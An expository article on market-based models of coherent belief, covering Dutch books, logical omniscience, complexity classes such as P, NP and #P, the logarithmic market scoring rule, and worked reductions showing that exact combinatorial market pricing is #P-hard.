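# Computational limits on market-based models of coherent belief

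## Beliefs as betting prices, and what makes a computation hard

Market-based models of belief treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is 60% likely is like a dealer who will buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. In these models, the dealer is rational if no trader can reliably make money from the posted prices. The idea dates from the 1920s and now underlies both the automated dealers that run some prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and a theory of how a machine might reason about mathematical claims before they are proved. In many of these settings, the prices that no trader could beat are well defined, but working them out can take more computing time than anyone has.

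### Probabilities as prices

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy arrived at the betting view independently and at almost the same time. Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926, but it was not published until 1931, after his death, so de Finetti published first. Both wanted to put a number on the strength of a belief. Ramsey rejected measuring the feeling of conviction, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take most for granted. The actions a person is prepared to take seemed a better guide, and bets are the easiest of these to put a number on.

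In the textbook chapter *The subjective theory*, Gillies describes an experiment for measuring belief. A psychologist asks Mr B to name a price for a ticket on some event, and only afterwards decides whether Mr B will buy or sell the ticket. If Mr B knew he would be buying, he would name a low price, and if he knew he would be selling, he would name a high one. Since he knows neither, he does best to name what he thinks the ticket is worth. The stakes have to be small relative to his wealth but large enough for him to think about. De Finetti ran a similar experiment in which his students and a porter gave betting rates on Italian football matches, and the porter nearly always did best.

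Traders call the ticket a security. It is a contract that pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. An agent that prices it at 60 cents has, by definition, a probability of 0.6 for the event.

Not every set of prices makes sense. Suppose an agent prices a ticket on rain at 60 cents and a ticket on no rain at 50 cents. A bookie sells the agent one of each for $1.10. Exactly one will pay.

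| | Gain on the rain ticket | Gain on the no-rain ticket | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | +40 cents | −50 cents | −10 cents |
| It stays dry | −60 cents | +50 cents | −10 cents |

The agent loses 10 cents whatever the weather, and would lose $100 if the tickets paid $1,000. If the prices had been 60 and 30 cents, the bookie would have bought both tickets for 90 cents, and the agent would again have lost 10 cents for certain. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's own prices but together lose the agent money in every possible outcome.

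The fault can be harder to see when the events overlap. Suppose an agent prices three tickets on a horse race, with "Ada wins" at 30 cents, "Bolt wins" at 20 cents, and "Ada or Bolt wins" at 40 cents. The bookie sells the agent the first two tickets for 50 cents and buys the third for 40. If either horse wins, the agent collects a dollar on one ticket and pays a dollar on another. If neither wins, no ticket pays. The bookie keeps 10 cents in every case. Each price looks reasonable alone, and the loss comes entirely from the logical relation between the tickets.

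Ramsey and de Finetti's result is that prices avoid a Dutch book exactly when they are coherent, a word de Finetti used in this sense in *La prévision* (1937). Prices are coherent when they agree with at least one probability distribution over complete outcomes, each of which settles every event in question. The proof that coherent prices avoid a Dutch book is short. Each ticket costs exactly its average payout under that distribution, so any combination of purchases and sales has an average gain of zero and therefore cannot lose money in every outcome. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved this half of the result in 1955. For the other half, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how a bookie can guarantee a profit from each way of breaking the rules of probability: a price below zero or above a dollar, a price other than a dollar for something certain,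 or prices that fail to add up, as in the horse race.

Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. An agent can refuse to bet, and a clever bookie may never come along. Alan Hájek pointed out that incoherent prices also expose an agent to a sure gain if the other party takes the wrong side of each bet, which would support a parallel "Czech book" argument for being incoherent. His solution is to let the agent accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. The sure loss is probably best read as a symptom of inconsistency in how the agent values bets. The agent at the racecourse valued the same prospect at 50 cents as two tickets and at 40 cents as one, which is a mistake whether or not anybody profits from it. Ramsey and de Finetti both took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency.

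### The price of a theorem

A theorem is true in every possible outcome, so a ticket that pays $1 if the theorem is true always pays, and its only coherent price is $1. If an agent offered the ticket for 99 cents, a bookie could buy it and make a guaranteed profit of one cent. A coherent agent must therefore be certain of every theorem, including those that nobody has proved and those whose shortest proof would fill a library. Philosophers call this condition logical omniscience.

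*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd decimal digit of π to illustrate the problem. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in logic any statement implies a true one. The laws of probability don't allow a statement to be more probable than something it implies, so a coherent agent must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the agent must assign probability zero to its being one.

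Someone who has not calculated the digit would sensibly price the ticket at about 10 cents, since there are ten digits and no reason to favour one. That price is incoherent whatever the digit is, because a bookie with a computer can look it up, buy the ticket if the digit is a 7 and sell it if not, and be certain of a profit. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the same group follow the philosopher Ellery Eells in calling de Finetti's condition implausibly strong, because a bookie who knows just one logical fact that the agent doesn't can make a Dutch book.

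The coherence test can favor a guess over a price that fits the evidence. An agent who guessed that the digit is not a 7, and priced the ticket at nothing, would be coherent in nine such cases out of ten, while an agent who honestly reports 10 cents fails every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar case, in which an agent must post odds on a sentence known to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. An extreme guess might avoid a sure loss, but an intermediate confidence better reflects the evidence.

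The difficulty lies in what counts as a possible outcome. To someone who hasn't calculated a given digit of π, it could be a 7 or a 3, but only one digit is consistent with arithmetic, and the agent can find out which only by calculating. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish this logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty, such as not knowing how a coin landed, which thinking alone can't resolve. Standard probability theory explains well how to learn from observing the coin, but it doesn't cover learning by calculation, because it assumes an ideal agent that has already done all the calculations.

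A finite calculation can determine the digit, but no procedure can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. A bounded reasoner, meaning one with limited computing time, also struggles with many questions that a procedure can decide. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm with a little effort that 43 × 37 = 1591, but far fewer can find the prime factors of 1591, even though the same fact answers both questions. The two questions differ in how much work they take, which is what complexity theory measures.

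### What makes a computation hard

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size n of the input. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, or 10,000 steps for n = 100. A method that needed 2ⁿ steps would take about 10³⁰ for the same n, and a machine doing a billion steps a second would need some 40 trillion years to finish. An algorithm runs in **polynomial time** if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n², and theorists treat "polynomial time" as the formal version of "feasible". Aaronson concedes that this convention fails in extreme cases, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is infeasible. But the convention has mostly matched practice, and it is convenient because a polynomial-time program that calls another polynomial-time program as a subroutine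 still runs in polynomial time.

**P** is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as testing whether a number is prime. **NP** is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, however hard they may be to find. Every problem in P is also in NP, so the letters do not stand for "non-polynomial". In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up only 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try.

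Theorists compare problems by **reduction**. They translate each case of one problem into a case of another, so that solving the second solves the first. Suppose someone wants to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Each country gets three true-or-false variables, such as "France is red", "France is green" and "France is blue". A logical formula then requires that every country has a colour and that no two neighbours share one. Any assignment that satisfies the formula gives a colouring of the map. The translation is quick, so a fast program for satisfying formulas could also colour maps quickly. Satisfying formulas must therefore be at least as hard as colouring maps.

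A problem is *hard* for a class when every problem in the class reduces to it in this way. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is *complete*. Satisfying a logical formula is NP-complete, and so are colouring a map, finding groups of mutual friends and tens of thousands of other problems. Each reduces to all the others, so a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

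Describing how hard prices are to compute requires another class of problems, because the probability of an event is a total over all the outcomes in which it happens, and finding one such outcome does not give the total. **#P** (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of counting problems that go with NP, such as how many groups of 300 mutual friends there are, or how many assignments satisfy a formula. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists, since anyone with the count can see whether it is zero, and it can be much harder. For example, given n workers, n jobs, and a table showing who can do which job, a polynomial-time algorithm can tell whether there is a way to give every worker a different suitable job. The number of ways to do this is called the permanent of the table, and Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing it is #P-complete, as Fortnow recounts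 in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in #P.

No one has proved that these hard problems lack fast algorithms. It is still unknown whether P equals NP, or whether polynomial-time algorithms can compute everything in #P. Calling a problem #P-hard means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in #P and NP, and most experts think no such algorithms exist. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that the field lacks the tools to prove strong lower bounds and so relies on assumptions. He listed among them the strong exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns how much time any algorithm needs to determine whether logical formulas can be satisfied. Fortnow called it "quite strong" but did not expect anyone to disprove it soon.

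In October 2026 OpenAI disproved it, together with the weaker exponential-time hypothesis. The new algorithm, which Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), decides whether a formula has a solution and counts the solutions, provided that each clause has at most some fixed number of variables. Its running time is roughly 2 to the power n log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than any true exponential but far faster than any polynomial. The meaning of #P-hardness is unchanged, but a claim that some price "needs exponential time" has lost its support if it rested on either hypothesis. A month later, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that no polynomial-size scheme of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. This is evidence that #P problems are hard, but it does not settle whether they can be solved in polynomial time, because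 an ordinary program can do more than add and multiply.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that his confidence that P and NP differ fell from 97% to 95% after the first result and rose to 96% after the second. Few people are better placed to judge, and his adjustments look like ordinary good reasoning. But if the question has a proof either way, they are incoherent by de Finetti's standard, which then allows only 100% or 0%.

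This kind of hardness concerns a problem's worst cases as its size grows. Fortnow notes that practical programs could still solve the formulas people care about if P and NP differ, and that an algorithm showing they are equal could be too slow to use. A hardness theorem about prices therefore rules out, on the usual assumptions, a fast method that is exact on every input. It leaves room for approximate prices, restricted sets of bets, and weaker standards, such as those I. J. Good and Ian Hacking proposed for limited agents, or the one Garrabrant and colleagues adopt, under which prices need only avoid exploitation by traders with limited computing time.

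## How the logarithmic market scoring rule keeps prices coherent

The bookie at the racecourse made a sure profit because the agent had priced three related tickets separately. Real betting markets often price related bets separately too. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) point out in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that money bet on a horse to win does not directly move the odds on that horse finishing in the top two, though logically it should. A combinatorial market handles related bets together. Its outcomes are complete combinations or orderings of events, and traders can bet on statements about them, such as "the Democrat wins Ohio and Florida but not Texas".

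With so many possible bets, two people rarely want opposite sides of the same one at once. The economist Robin Hanson called this the thin market problem. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), he proposed replacing the second person with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price for every bet. Whoever runs it agrees in advance to lose up to a fixed sum to better-informed traders. The version that became standard is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR.

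### From shares to prices

The LMSR has one basic security for each outcome, and exactly one of these will pay $1. The program keeps a tally q of how many shares of each security traders hold, with qᵢ for outcome i. Everything else follows from a single function of the tally, the cost function:

C(q) = b ln Σᵢ exp(qᵢ/b)

The sum runs over all outcomes, and b is a positive constant called the liquidity parameter. When a trade changes the tally from q to q′, the trader pays C(q′) − C(q). If that difference is negative, the trader receives money. Once the outcome is known, the operator pays $1 for each share of the winning security.

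The quoted price is the cost per share of a very small purchase, which is the derivative of C with respect to qᵢ:

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b)

The price rises as a trader buys, and the difference in C is the total of the prices along the way. This total depends only on where the tally starts and ends, so splitting an order into pieces saves no money, and a trader who buys and immediately sells back gets back exactly what they paid.

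These prices are positive and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over the outcomes. Most traders will want a compound security, one that pays if any of several outcomes happens. Owning a share of it is the same as owning one share of each of those outcomes, so its price is the sum of their prices. In an LMSR market on the horse race, the outcomes would be "Ada wins", "Bolt wins" and "neither wins", and the price of "Ada or Bolt wins" would always equal the price of "Ada wins" plus the price of "Bolt wins".

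All the prices come from one probability distribution, so they are coherent and don't allow arbitrage, which is a sure profit from prices that contradict one another. Large orders don't allow it either, because prices move against the trader as the order fills, so a bundle never costs less than it would at the prices when the order began.

The rule guarantees coherent prices only with respect to the logical relations that the operator has built into the list of outcomes. If two unproved conjectures cannot both be true and nobody has noticed, the list will include the impossible combination, and the rule will give it a price above zero.

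### A trade on two events

Let A be rain on Monday and B rain on Tuesday, which gives four possible outcomes. The operator sets b = 100 and starts with no shares outstanding. A trader then buys 100 ln 3 ≈ 109.86 shares of "A and B", which raises the exponential for this outcome from 1 to 3.

| Outcome | exp(q/b) before | Price before | exp(q/b) after | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1/4 | 3 | 1/2 |
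| A, not B | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/6 |
| B, not A | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Neither | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Sum | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The cost function rises from 100 ln 4 = 138.63 to 100 ln 6 = 179.18, so the trader pays $40.55, or about 37 cents a share. The price of "A and B" doubles from 1/4 to 1/2. The price of A rises from 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, although nobody traded A. The price of B rises by the same amount, and the price of "A or B" rises from 3/4 to 5/6.

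A trader with no opinion about Monday can still bet that rain on Monday makes rain on Tuesday more likely. Starting again from the opening prices, the trader buys 40.55 shares of "A and B" and sells 69.31 shares of "A, not B". The four exponentials become 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, which still sum to 4, so the trade costs nothing up front. If Monday is dry, neither side owes anything. The implied probability of rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the price of rain on Monday stays at 1/2.

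Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proved that under the logarithmic rule, a bet on event A given event B never changes the probability of B. With three or more outcomes, no other market scoring rule has this property. It is useful when people know about different things, because a specialist can correct the probability of A given B without changing the probability of B, on which the specialist has taken no risk.

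### Why a trader reports honestly

The "scoring rule" in the name is an older method of paying a single forecaster, who reports a probability rᵢ for each outcome and receives a fixed amount plus b ln rᵢ if outcome i happens. The logarithmic rule dates from a 1952 paper by I. J. Good. It is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that forecasters who want the highest average payment should report what they believe.

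Ten forecasters paid in this way may give ten different forecasts, and there is no good general method for merging them. Hanson's solution was to have them take turns using one shared scoring rule. Anyone may replace the current report with a new one if they pay the previous forecaster's score and receive their own. Someone who changes the probabilities from p to p′ therefore earns b ln(p′ᵢ/pᵢ) if outcome i happens, which is a loss if they lowered that outcome's probability.

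Trading shares comes to the same thing. Taking logarithms of the price formula gives

qᵢ − C(q) = b ln pᵢ

A trader who moves the tally from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q) and collects q′ᵢ − qᵢ if outcome i happens. The profit in that outcome is again b ln(p′ᵢ/pᵢ). Chen and Pennock's *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* instead derives the cost function by requiring the two schemes to give the same profit in every outcome.

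In the first trade above, the price of "A and B" doubled, so the trader gains 100 ln 2 = $69.31 if it rains on both days and loses the $40.55 otherwise. If the trader believes that "A and B" has a 50% chance, the expected profit is $14.38. Stopping at 40 cents or continuing to 60 cents would have given an expected profit of $12.34.

For any trader with beliefs π, the average profit falls short of its maximum by b Σᵢ πᵢ ln(πᵢ/p′ᵢ), where p′ are the final prices. This shortfall is zero when the prices match the beliefs and positive otherwise, so the trader does best on average by trading until the prices equal their own probabilities.

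The argument assumes that the trader is risk-neutral, caring only about average profit, and myopic, considering only the current trade. A cautious trader would stop before the prices matched their beliefs. Chen and Pennock (2010) explain in *Designing Markets for Prediction* that a trader who expects to come back might bluff by pushing the price the wrong way, waiting for others to follow, and then profiting from the correction. A successful bluff makes the prices less accurate, but the formula keeps them coherent whatever traders believe or intend. However, Chen and colleagues cite a result that truthful reporting is an equilibrium even for forward-looking traders if their private information is independent given the true outcome.

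### What the operator can lose

The operator loses whatever the traders gain. When those gains are added up, the intermediate prices cancel, because each trader's closing price is the next trader's opening price. In *LOPMM*, Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026) give the operator's resulting loss as b times the logarithm of the ratio of the true outcome's final price to its opening price. The final price can't exceed 1, so if N outcomes all open at 1/N, the loss can't exceed b ln N, however many people trade.

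With four outcomes and b = 100, the market maker can lose at most 100 ln 4 = $138.63. If it rains on both days, the first trader wins half of that, and later traders who push the price of "A and B" from 1/2 towards 1 can win the other half.

The operator is buying information with this money. Someone with an excellent weather forecast can expect to profit from an LMSR market even though its prices are coherent, and the bound limits the combined profit of all such traders. The operator decides how much to offer by setting b, which Chen and Pennock describe as "more art than science". With b = 10, the same move from 1/4 to 1/2 would take only 10.99 shares and cost $4.05, and the operator would risk at most $13.86, but small trades would move the prices a lot. With a very large b, even heavy trading would barely move them.

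Taking bets on every combination of events has the same maximum loss as taking bets on each event separately. With b = 100, separate markets on A and B would each have two outcomes and a maximum loss of 100 ln 2 = $69.31. Their total is $138.63, the same as for a single market on all four combinations. In general, n yes-or-no events have 2ⁿ combined outcomes, so the combined market's maximum loss is b ln 2ⁿ = n × b ln 2, which is also the total for n separate markets with the same b.

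When the opening prices are unequal, Hanson compares average losses. If traders eventually become certain of the truth, the operator's average loss, weighted by the opening prices, is b times the entropy of those prices, −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The entropy of a joint distribution is never more than the sum of the entropies of its separate events. Suppose everyone knew that Monday and Tuesday would have the same weather, with an even chance of rain. With b = 100, a combined market would cost $69.31 on average, while two separate markets would cost $138.63 because the operator would pay for the same information twice. These are averages, and a single outcome that opens at 1 cent and then happens can cost the operator 100 ln 100 = $460.52.

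An operator could instead run an independent LMSR for every combination of events. Moshrefi and colleagues count 2ⁿ − 1 such markets for n events. Each would need its own subsidy, and their prices could contradict one another. A single distribution avoids both problems, but the operator then has to compute with it.

### A sum over every outcome

The denominator of the price formula has one term for each outcome, and adding one unrelated yes-or-no question doubles the number of outcomes. A market on the winning party in each of the fifty US states has 2⁵⁰ outcomes, about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer adding a billion terms a second would take 13 days to compute one price. Papireddygari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers*, note that such a market has 2 to the power 2⁵⁰ possible securities, so the program can't store a list of prices and must compute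 each one on request.

The number of outcomes grows even faster for rankings. A race with n horses has n! possible finishing orders, and for 20 horses the same computer would need 77 years. Hanson estimated in 2003 that an explicit table of outcomes became infeasible at about thirty yes-or-no variables. Faster machines don't help much, since doubling the speed allows only one more variable.

Real demand goes far beyond this. By 2026, parlays, which are bets that pay only if several events all turn out as specified, made up about 22% of trading volume on the US prediction exchange Kalshi. In one 12-hour sample, Moshrefi and colleagues counted 438,015 parlay trades, built from 5,251 underlying markets. A single LMSR covering all those markets would have up to 2⁵²⁵¹ outcomes, a number with 1,581 digits. Kalshi and its rival Polymarket instead ask outside trading firms to quote a price for each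 parlay, partly because federal rules bar the exchanges from taking either side of a trade.

In a physical system at a fixed temperature, the probability of each state is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), and the sum of these terms over all states is called the partition function. The LMSR has the same form, with outcomes as states, qᵢ as minus the energy and b as the temperature. *Design and Analysis of a Synthetic Prediction Market using Dynamic Convex Sets* (2021) identifies LMSR prices as a Boltzmann distribution, the physicists' name for these probabilities, and *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014) identifies the cost function with the logarithm of the partition function. Similar exponential weights also appear in algorithms that learn which of several experts to trust.

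A long sum is not always a hard one. Suppose traders bet only on single events, and let qₖ now stand for the number of shares held in "event k happens". The sum over 2ⁿ outcomes then factors into a product of n terms:

(1 + exp(q₁/b)) × (1 + exp(q₂/b)) × … × (1 + exp(qₙ/b))

If each bet concerns only one of the fifty states, the sum splits into fifty factors, which a computer can multiply in well under a second. A bet on "A and B" links two events, so their factors no longer separate. A few such links are manageable, but when many bets overlap, there may be no obvious way to split the sum into small pieces. Hanson recognised that updating the prices could be intractable in the worst case and left open how to reduce the computation. Chen and colleagues later proved that computing exact prices is #P-hard even when the market allows only very simple bets.

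## Why exact combinatorial prices are #P-hard

Chen and colleagues proved their theorems by reduction. They took counting problems that earlier work had shown to be #P-hard, and worked out which purchases by traders would make it possible to calculate the count from the LMSR's prices. A program that could price every such market quickly could therefore count quickly. Their reductions cover bets that a horse finishes in a given position, bets that one horse beats another, and bets that at least one of two events happens.

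### Betting on a horse's position

Suppose n horses race and traders can buy only tickets such as "Ada finishes third". Let qᵢⱼ be the number of shares held in "horse i finishes in position j", and write mᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢⱼ/b) in row i and column j of a table M, the market matrix. Every finishing order pays out on exactly n tickets, one for each horse. Its term in the LMSR's sum is therefore a product of n entries of M, with one from each row and one from each column. Adding these products over all n! orders gives the permanent of M, so the cost function is

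C = b ln perm(M)

In Valiant's problem of workers and jobs, the table has a 1 for each job a worker can do and a 0 for each job they can't. The product for an assignment is 1 if every worker gets a job they can do and 0 otherwise, so the permanent counts the suitable assignments.

The market maker also has to compute permanents, but never of a table containing a 0, because exp(q/b) is positive however many shares traders sell. Chen and colleagues therefore use remainders to represent the workers' table. Let N = n! + 1. Where the workers' table has a 0, traders buy b ln N shares, which makes the market entry N. Where it has a 1, they buy b ln(N + 1) shares, which makes the entry N + 1. Dividing these entries by N leaves remainders of 0 and 1, which match the workers' table. Adding and multiplying preserve this match, so the two permanents also leave the same remainder when divided by N. The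 workers' permanent is at most n!, which is less than N, so it equals that remainder.

The smallest interesting case has two workers. The first can do either job and the second can do only job 2. The table therefore has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and its permanent is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. Here N = 3, and the market matrix has rows (4, 4) and (3, 4). With b = 100, traders hold 109.86 shares of "horse 2 finishes first" and 138.63 shares of each of the other three tickets.

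| Finishing order | Weight | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Horse 1, then horse 2 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4/7 |
| Horse 2, then horse 1 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 3/7 |
| Sum | 28 | 1 |

Someone who knows the holdings and sees that "horse 1 finishes first" costs 4/7 of a dollar can use that price to count the suitable assignments. The weight of that order is 16, so the sum must be 16 ÷ (4/7) = 28. Dividing 28 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so there is one suitable assignment.

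With more horses, one price is not enough, because many finishing orders put horse 1 first. The price of a ticket on horse 1 finishing first is m₁₁ × perm(M₁)/perm(M), where M₁ is M without its first row and column, and perm(M₁) is also unknown. But M₁ is the market matrix of a race with one fewer horse and one fewer position. A price from that market relates perm(M₁) to the permanent of an even smaller matrix, and after n − 1 prices the remaining matrix is a single entry.

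Suppose there are three workers, each able to do two of three jobs, with rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Then N = 7, and the market entries are 8 for each 1 and 7 for each 0. In the three-horse market, "horse 1 finishes first" costs 960/2711. In the two-horse market left after removing horse 1, "horse 2 finishes first" costs 8/15, so that market's permanent is (8 × 8) ÷ (8/15) = 120. The full permanent is then (8 × 120) ÷ (960/2711) = 2711. Dividing 2711 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, which is the number of ways to assign the jobs.

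### Betting that one horse beats another

In the second market, traders bet on tickets such as "Ada beats Bolt". The underlying problem is to count the complete finishing orders that fit a partial ranking, such as one in which Ada beat both Bolt and Comet. Mathematicians call these orders the linear extensions of the partial ranking, and counting them is #P-hard in general.

For each known result, a trader buys b ln(n!) shares of the matching ticket. Each purchase multiplies the weight of every finishing order that agrees with that result by n!, which is 6 for three horses.

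| Finishing order | Ada beats Bolt | Ada beats Comet | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, Bolt, Comet | yes | yes | 36 |
| Ada, Comet, Bolt | yes | yes | 36 |
| Bolt, Ada, Comet | no | yes | 6 |
| Comet, Ada, Bolt | yes | no | 6 |
| Bolt, Comet, Ada | no | no | 1 |
| Comet, Bolt, Ada | no | no | 1 |
| Sum | | | 86 |

Dividing 86 by 36 and rounding down gives 2, the correct count. In general, with k known results, an order that fits them all weighs (n!)ᵏ, and an order that breaks at least one weighs at most (n!)ᵏ⁻¹. If at least one order fits everything, fewer than n! orders break a result, so their combined weight is less than (n!)ᵏ and adds less than 1 to the quotient before rounding.

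We can calculate the sum from the ticket's price just before and just after each purchase. If D is the sum before a purchase, the sum afterwards is n! × D × (price before)/(price after). In the example, D starts at 6. Buying "Ada beats Bolt" raises its price from 1/2 to 6/7, which gives a sum of 21. It also raises the price of "Ada beats Comet" from 1/2 to 13/21, because Ada's beating Bolt is evidence that Ada finished near the front. Buying "Ada beats Comet" then raises its price to 39/43, and the sum becomes 6 × 21 × (13/21) / (39/43) = 86.

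### Betting on two events at once

The third market has n yes-or-no events, and each ticket pays if at least one of two things happens, such as "it rains on Monday or it rains on Tuesday". Each part can also be a negation, as in "it is dry on Monday or it rains on Tuesday". A list of such conditions, all of which must hold, is a 2-SAT formula. Deciding whether some outcome satisfies the whole list takes polynomial time, but counting the outcomes that do (#2-SAT) is #P-hard.

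The method is the same as for pairs of horses, except that each order is for b ln 2ⁿ shares. In the example with two conditions about rain, there are two events, so each purchase multiplies by 4 the weight of every outcome that satisfies its condition. The two outcomes with rain on Tuesday satisfy both conditions and have weight 16 each. The two with a dry Tuesday satisfy one condition and have weight 4 each. The weights sum to 40, and dividing by 16 gives 2.5, which rounds down to 2, the number of outcomes that satisfy both conditions.

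Buying "A and B" has the same effect on prices as selling "not A or not B", because exactly one of those two tickets pays. The theorem therefore also covers bets that two events both happen, which are the shortest parlays. An LMSR that sold only these parlays, with either side of each event available, would be #P-hard to run exactly. Bets on single events are easy to price because the sum splits into small factors, so the difficulty can begin with bets on two events. Some bets on two or more events are still easy to price, including bets on how far a team gets in a knockout tournament.

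### Charging for an order is just as hard

Chen and colleagues show that charging for each order without posting prices is no easier than computing the prices. The cost function is b times the logarithm of the sum over outcomes, so anyone who knows the cost can recover the sum. The opening cost is easy to calculate because the sum starts out equal to the number of outcomes. Adding the bill for the first order to the opening cost gives the new cost, and therefore the new sum.

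In the rain market with b = 100, a trader who buys both conditions in one order pays 100 ln(40/4) = $230.26. The trader can work out from this price that the sum is now 40 and that two outcomes satisfy the conditions. With many events and a long list of conditions, the trader could use the price to work out the answer to a counting problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The operator's worst possible loss is easy to calculate, even when the price of a single ticket is too hard to compute. For position bets on 20 horses with b = 100, that loss is 100 ln 20! ≈ $4,234.

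### Matching traders with one another

In a betting exchange without a market maker, an auctioneer collects offers and accepts a set of them only if the money taken covers the payout in every outcome. Suppose Ada, Bolt and Comet are the only runners in a race, and three people each offer 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if their runner wins. If each backs a different runner, the auctioneer can accept all three offers, take $1.20 and pay out $1. If each had offered 30 cents, there would have been no trade, because 90 cents would not cover the payout. An LMSR would have quoted all three a price in either case.

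For position bets, Chen and colleagues cite a polynomial-time matching algorithm, provided that the auctioneer may fill part of an order, but pricing the same bets is #P-hard. Pricing is harder because the market maker has to sum over all outcomes, while the auctioneer has to guard against only the worst one. Finding the worst outcome means assigning horses to positions so that the total payout is as large as possible, which standard methods do quickly. Adding up the weights of all the assignments means computing a permanent.

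The cost function connects the two tasks. If K is the number of outcomes and the largest payout in any of them is max q, then

max q ≤ C(q) ≤ max q + b ln K

As b shrinks, the LMSR's cost approaches the auctioneer's worst-case payout. With a larger b, the other outcomes also contribute to the cost, so computing it involves a counting problem.

Matching can also be hard. Suppose three people each offer 70 cents for a different ticket: "Ada beats Bolt", "Bolt beats Comet", and "Comet beats Ada". At most two of the tickets can pay, so the auctioneer can accept all three offers for $2.10 and be sure of a profit of at least 10 cents. Finding such combinations among many overlapping pair bets is NP-hard.

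| Bets allowed | Matching orders | Exact LMSR prices |
|---|---|---|
| A horse finishes in a given position | Polynomial time, if orders are divisible | #P-hard |
| One horse beats another | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Any logical formula, divisible orders | co-NP-complete | #P-hard, even with two events per bet |
| Any logical formula, all-or-nothing orders | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | #P-hard, even with two events per bet |

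The class co-NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is no. When orders are divisible, the proof that the auctioneer can't guarantee a profit is a probability distribution under which nobody has offered more than their ticket is worth on average. If no such distribution exists, some combination of the offers guarantees a profit. This is de Finetti's theorem again, with the auctioneer looking for a Dutch book against all the bidders together instead of a single agent.

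With all-or-nothing orders, the auctioneer must determine whether some set of orders brings in enough money to cover the payout in every outcome. Questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" make up the second level of the **polynomial hierarchy**. Higher levels allow more alternating choices and replies, such as whether a chess player can force a win within a fixed number of moves.

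Exact pricing is at least as hard as every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, because Seinosuke Toda proved that a program with access to answers for a #P-hard problem could solve them all in polynomial time. So a fast, exact price calculator for two-event bets could be used to match all-or-nothing orders on arbitrary formulas quickly. Exact pricing isn't much harder than counting, though, because all the quantities Chen and colleagues study reduce to problems in #P.

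### What the proofs ask of a market

The theorems apply to a program that must price every possible set of holdings exactly. The holdings in the proofs look nothing like ordinary betting, and for position bets, the prices look ordinary except in digits too small for any trader to care about.

For a 20-horse race, N is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. With b = 100, traders in the construction hold about 4,234 shares of each of the 400 tickets. The holdings that encode a 0 and a 1 in the workers' table differ by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ of a share. Every ticket therefore costs 5 cents to more than fifteen decimal places, and an exchange that rounds to the nearest cent could correctly quote 5 cents for all of them. The answer to the counting problem depends on later digits. The market's permanent is a 387-digit number, and recovering it exactly requires prices to roughly that many digits. Complexity theory treats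 this precision as reasonable because the number of digits is polynomial in the number of horses.

The constructions for pairs of horses and for two events are more robust. They depend on large orders instead of tiny differences, and the orders can be rounded up to whole shares, because buying more than b ln 2ⁿ shares works just as well. With somewhat larger orders, the two-event construction needs only a little more than one binary digit of precision per event, or under twenty decimal digits for fifty events. But the orders are strange bets. With fifty events and b = 100, the first one is for 3,466 shares and costs $3,437. The buyer makes $29 if the condition holds and loses $3,437 if it doesn't. Afterwards the ticket's price is about one part in 3 × 10¹⁵ below a dollar.

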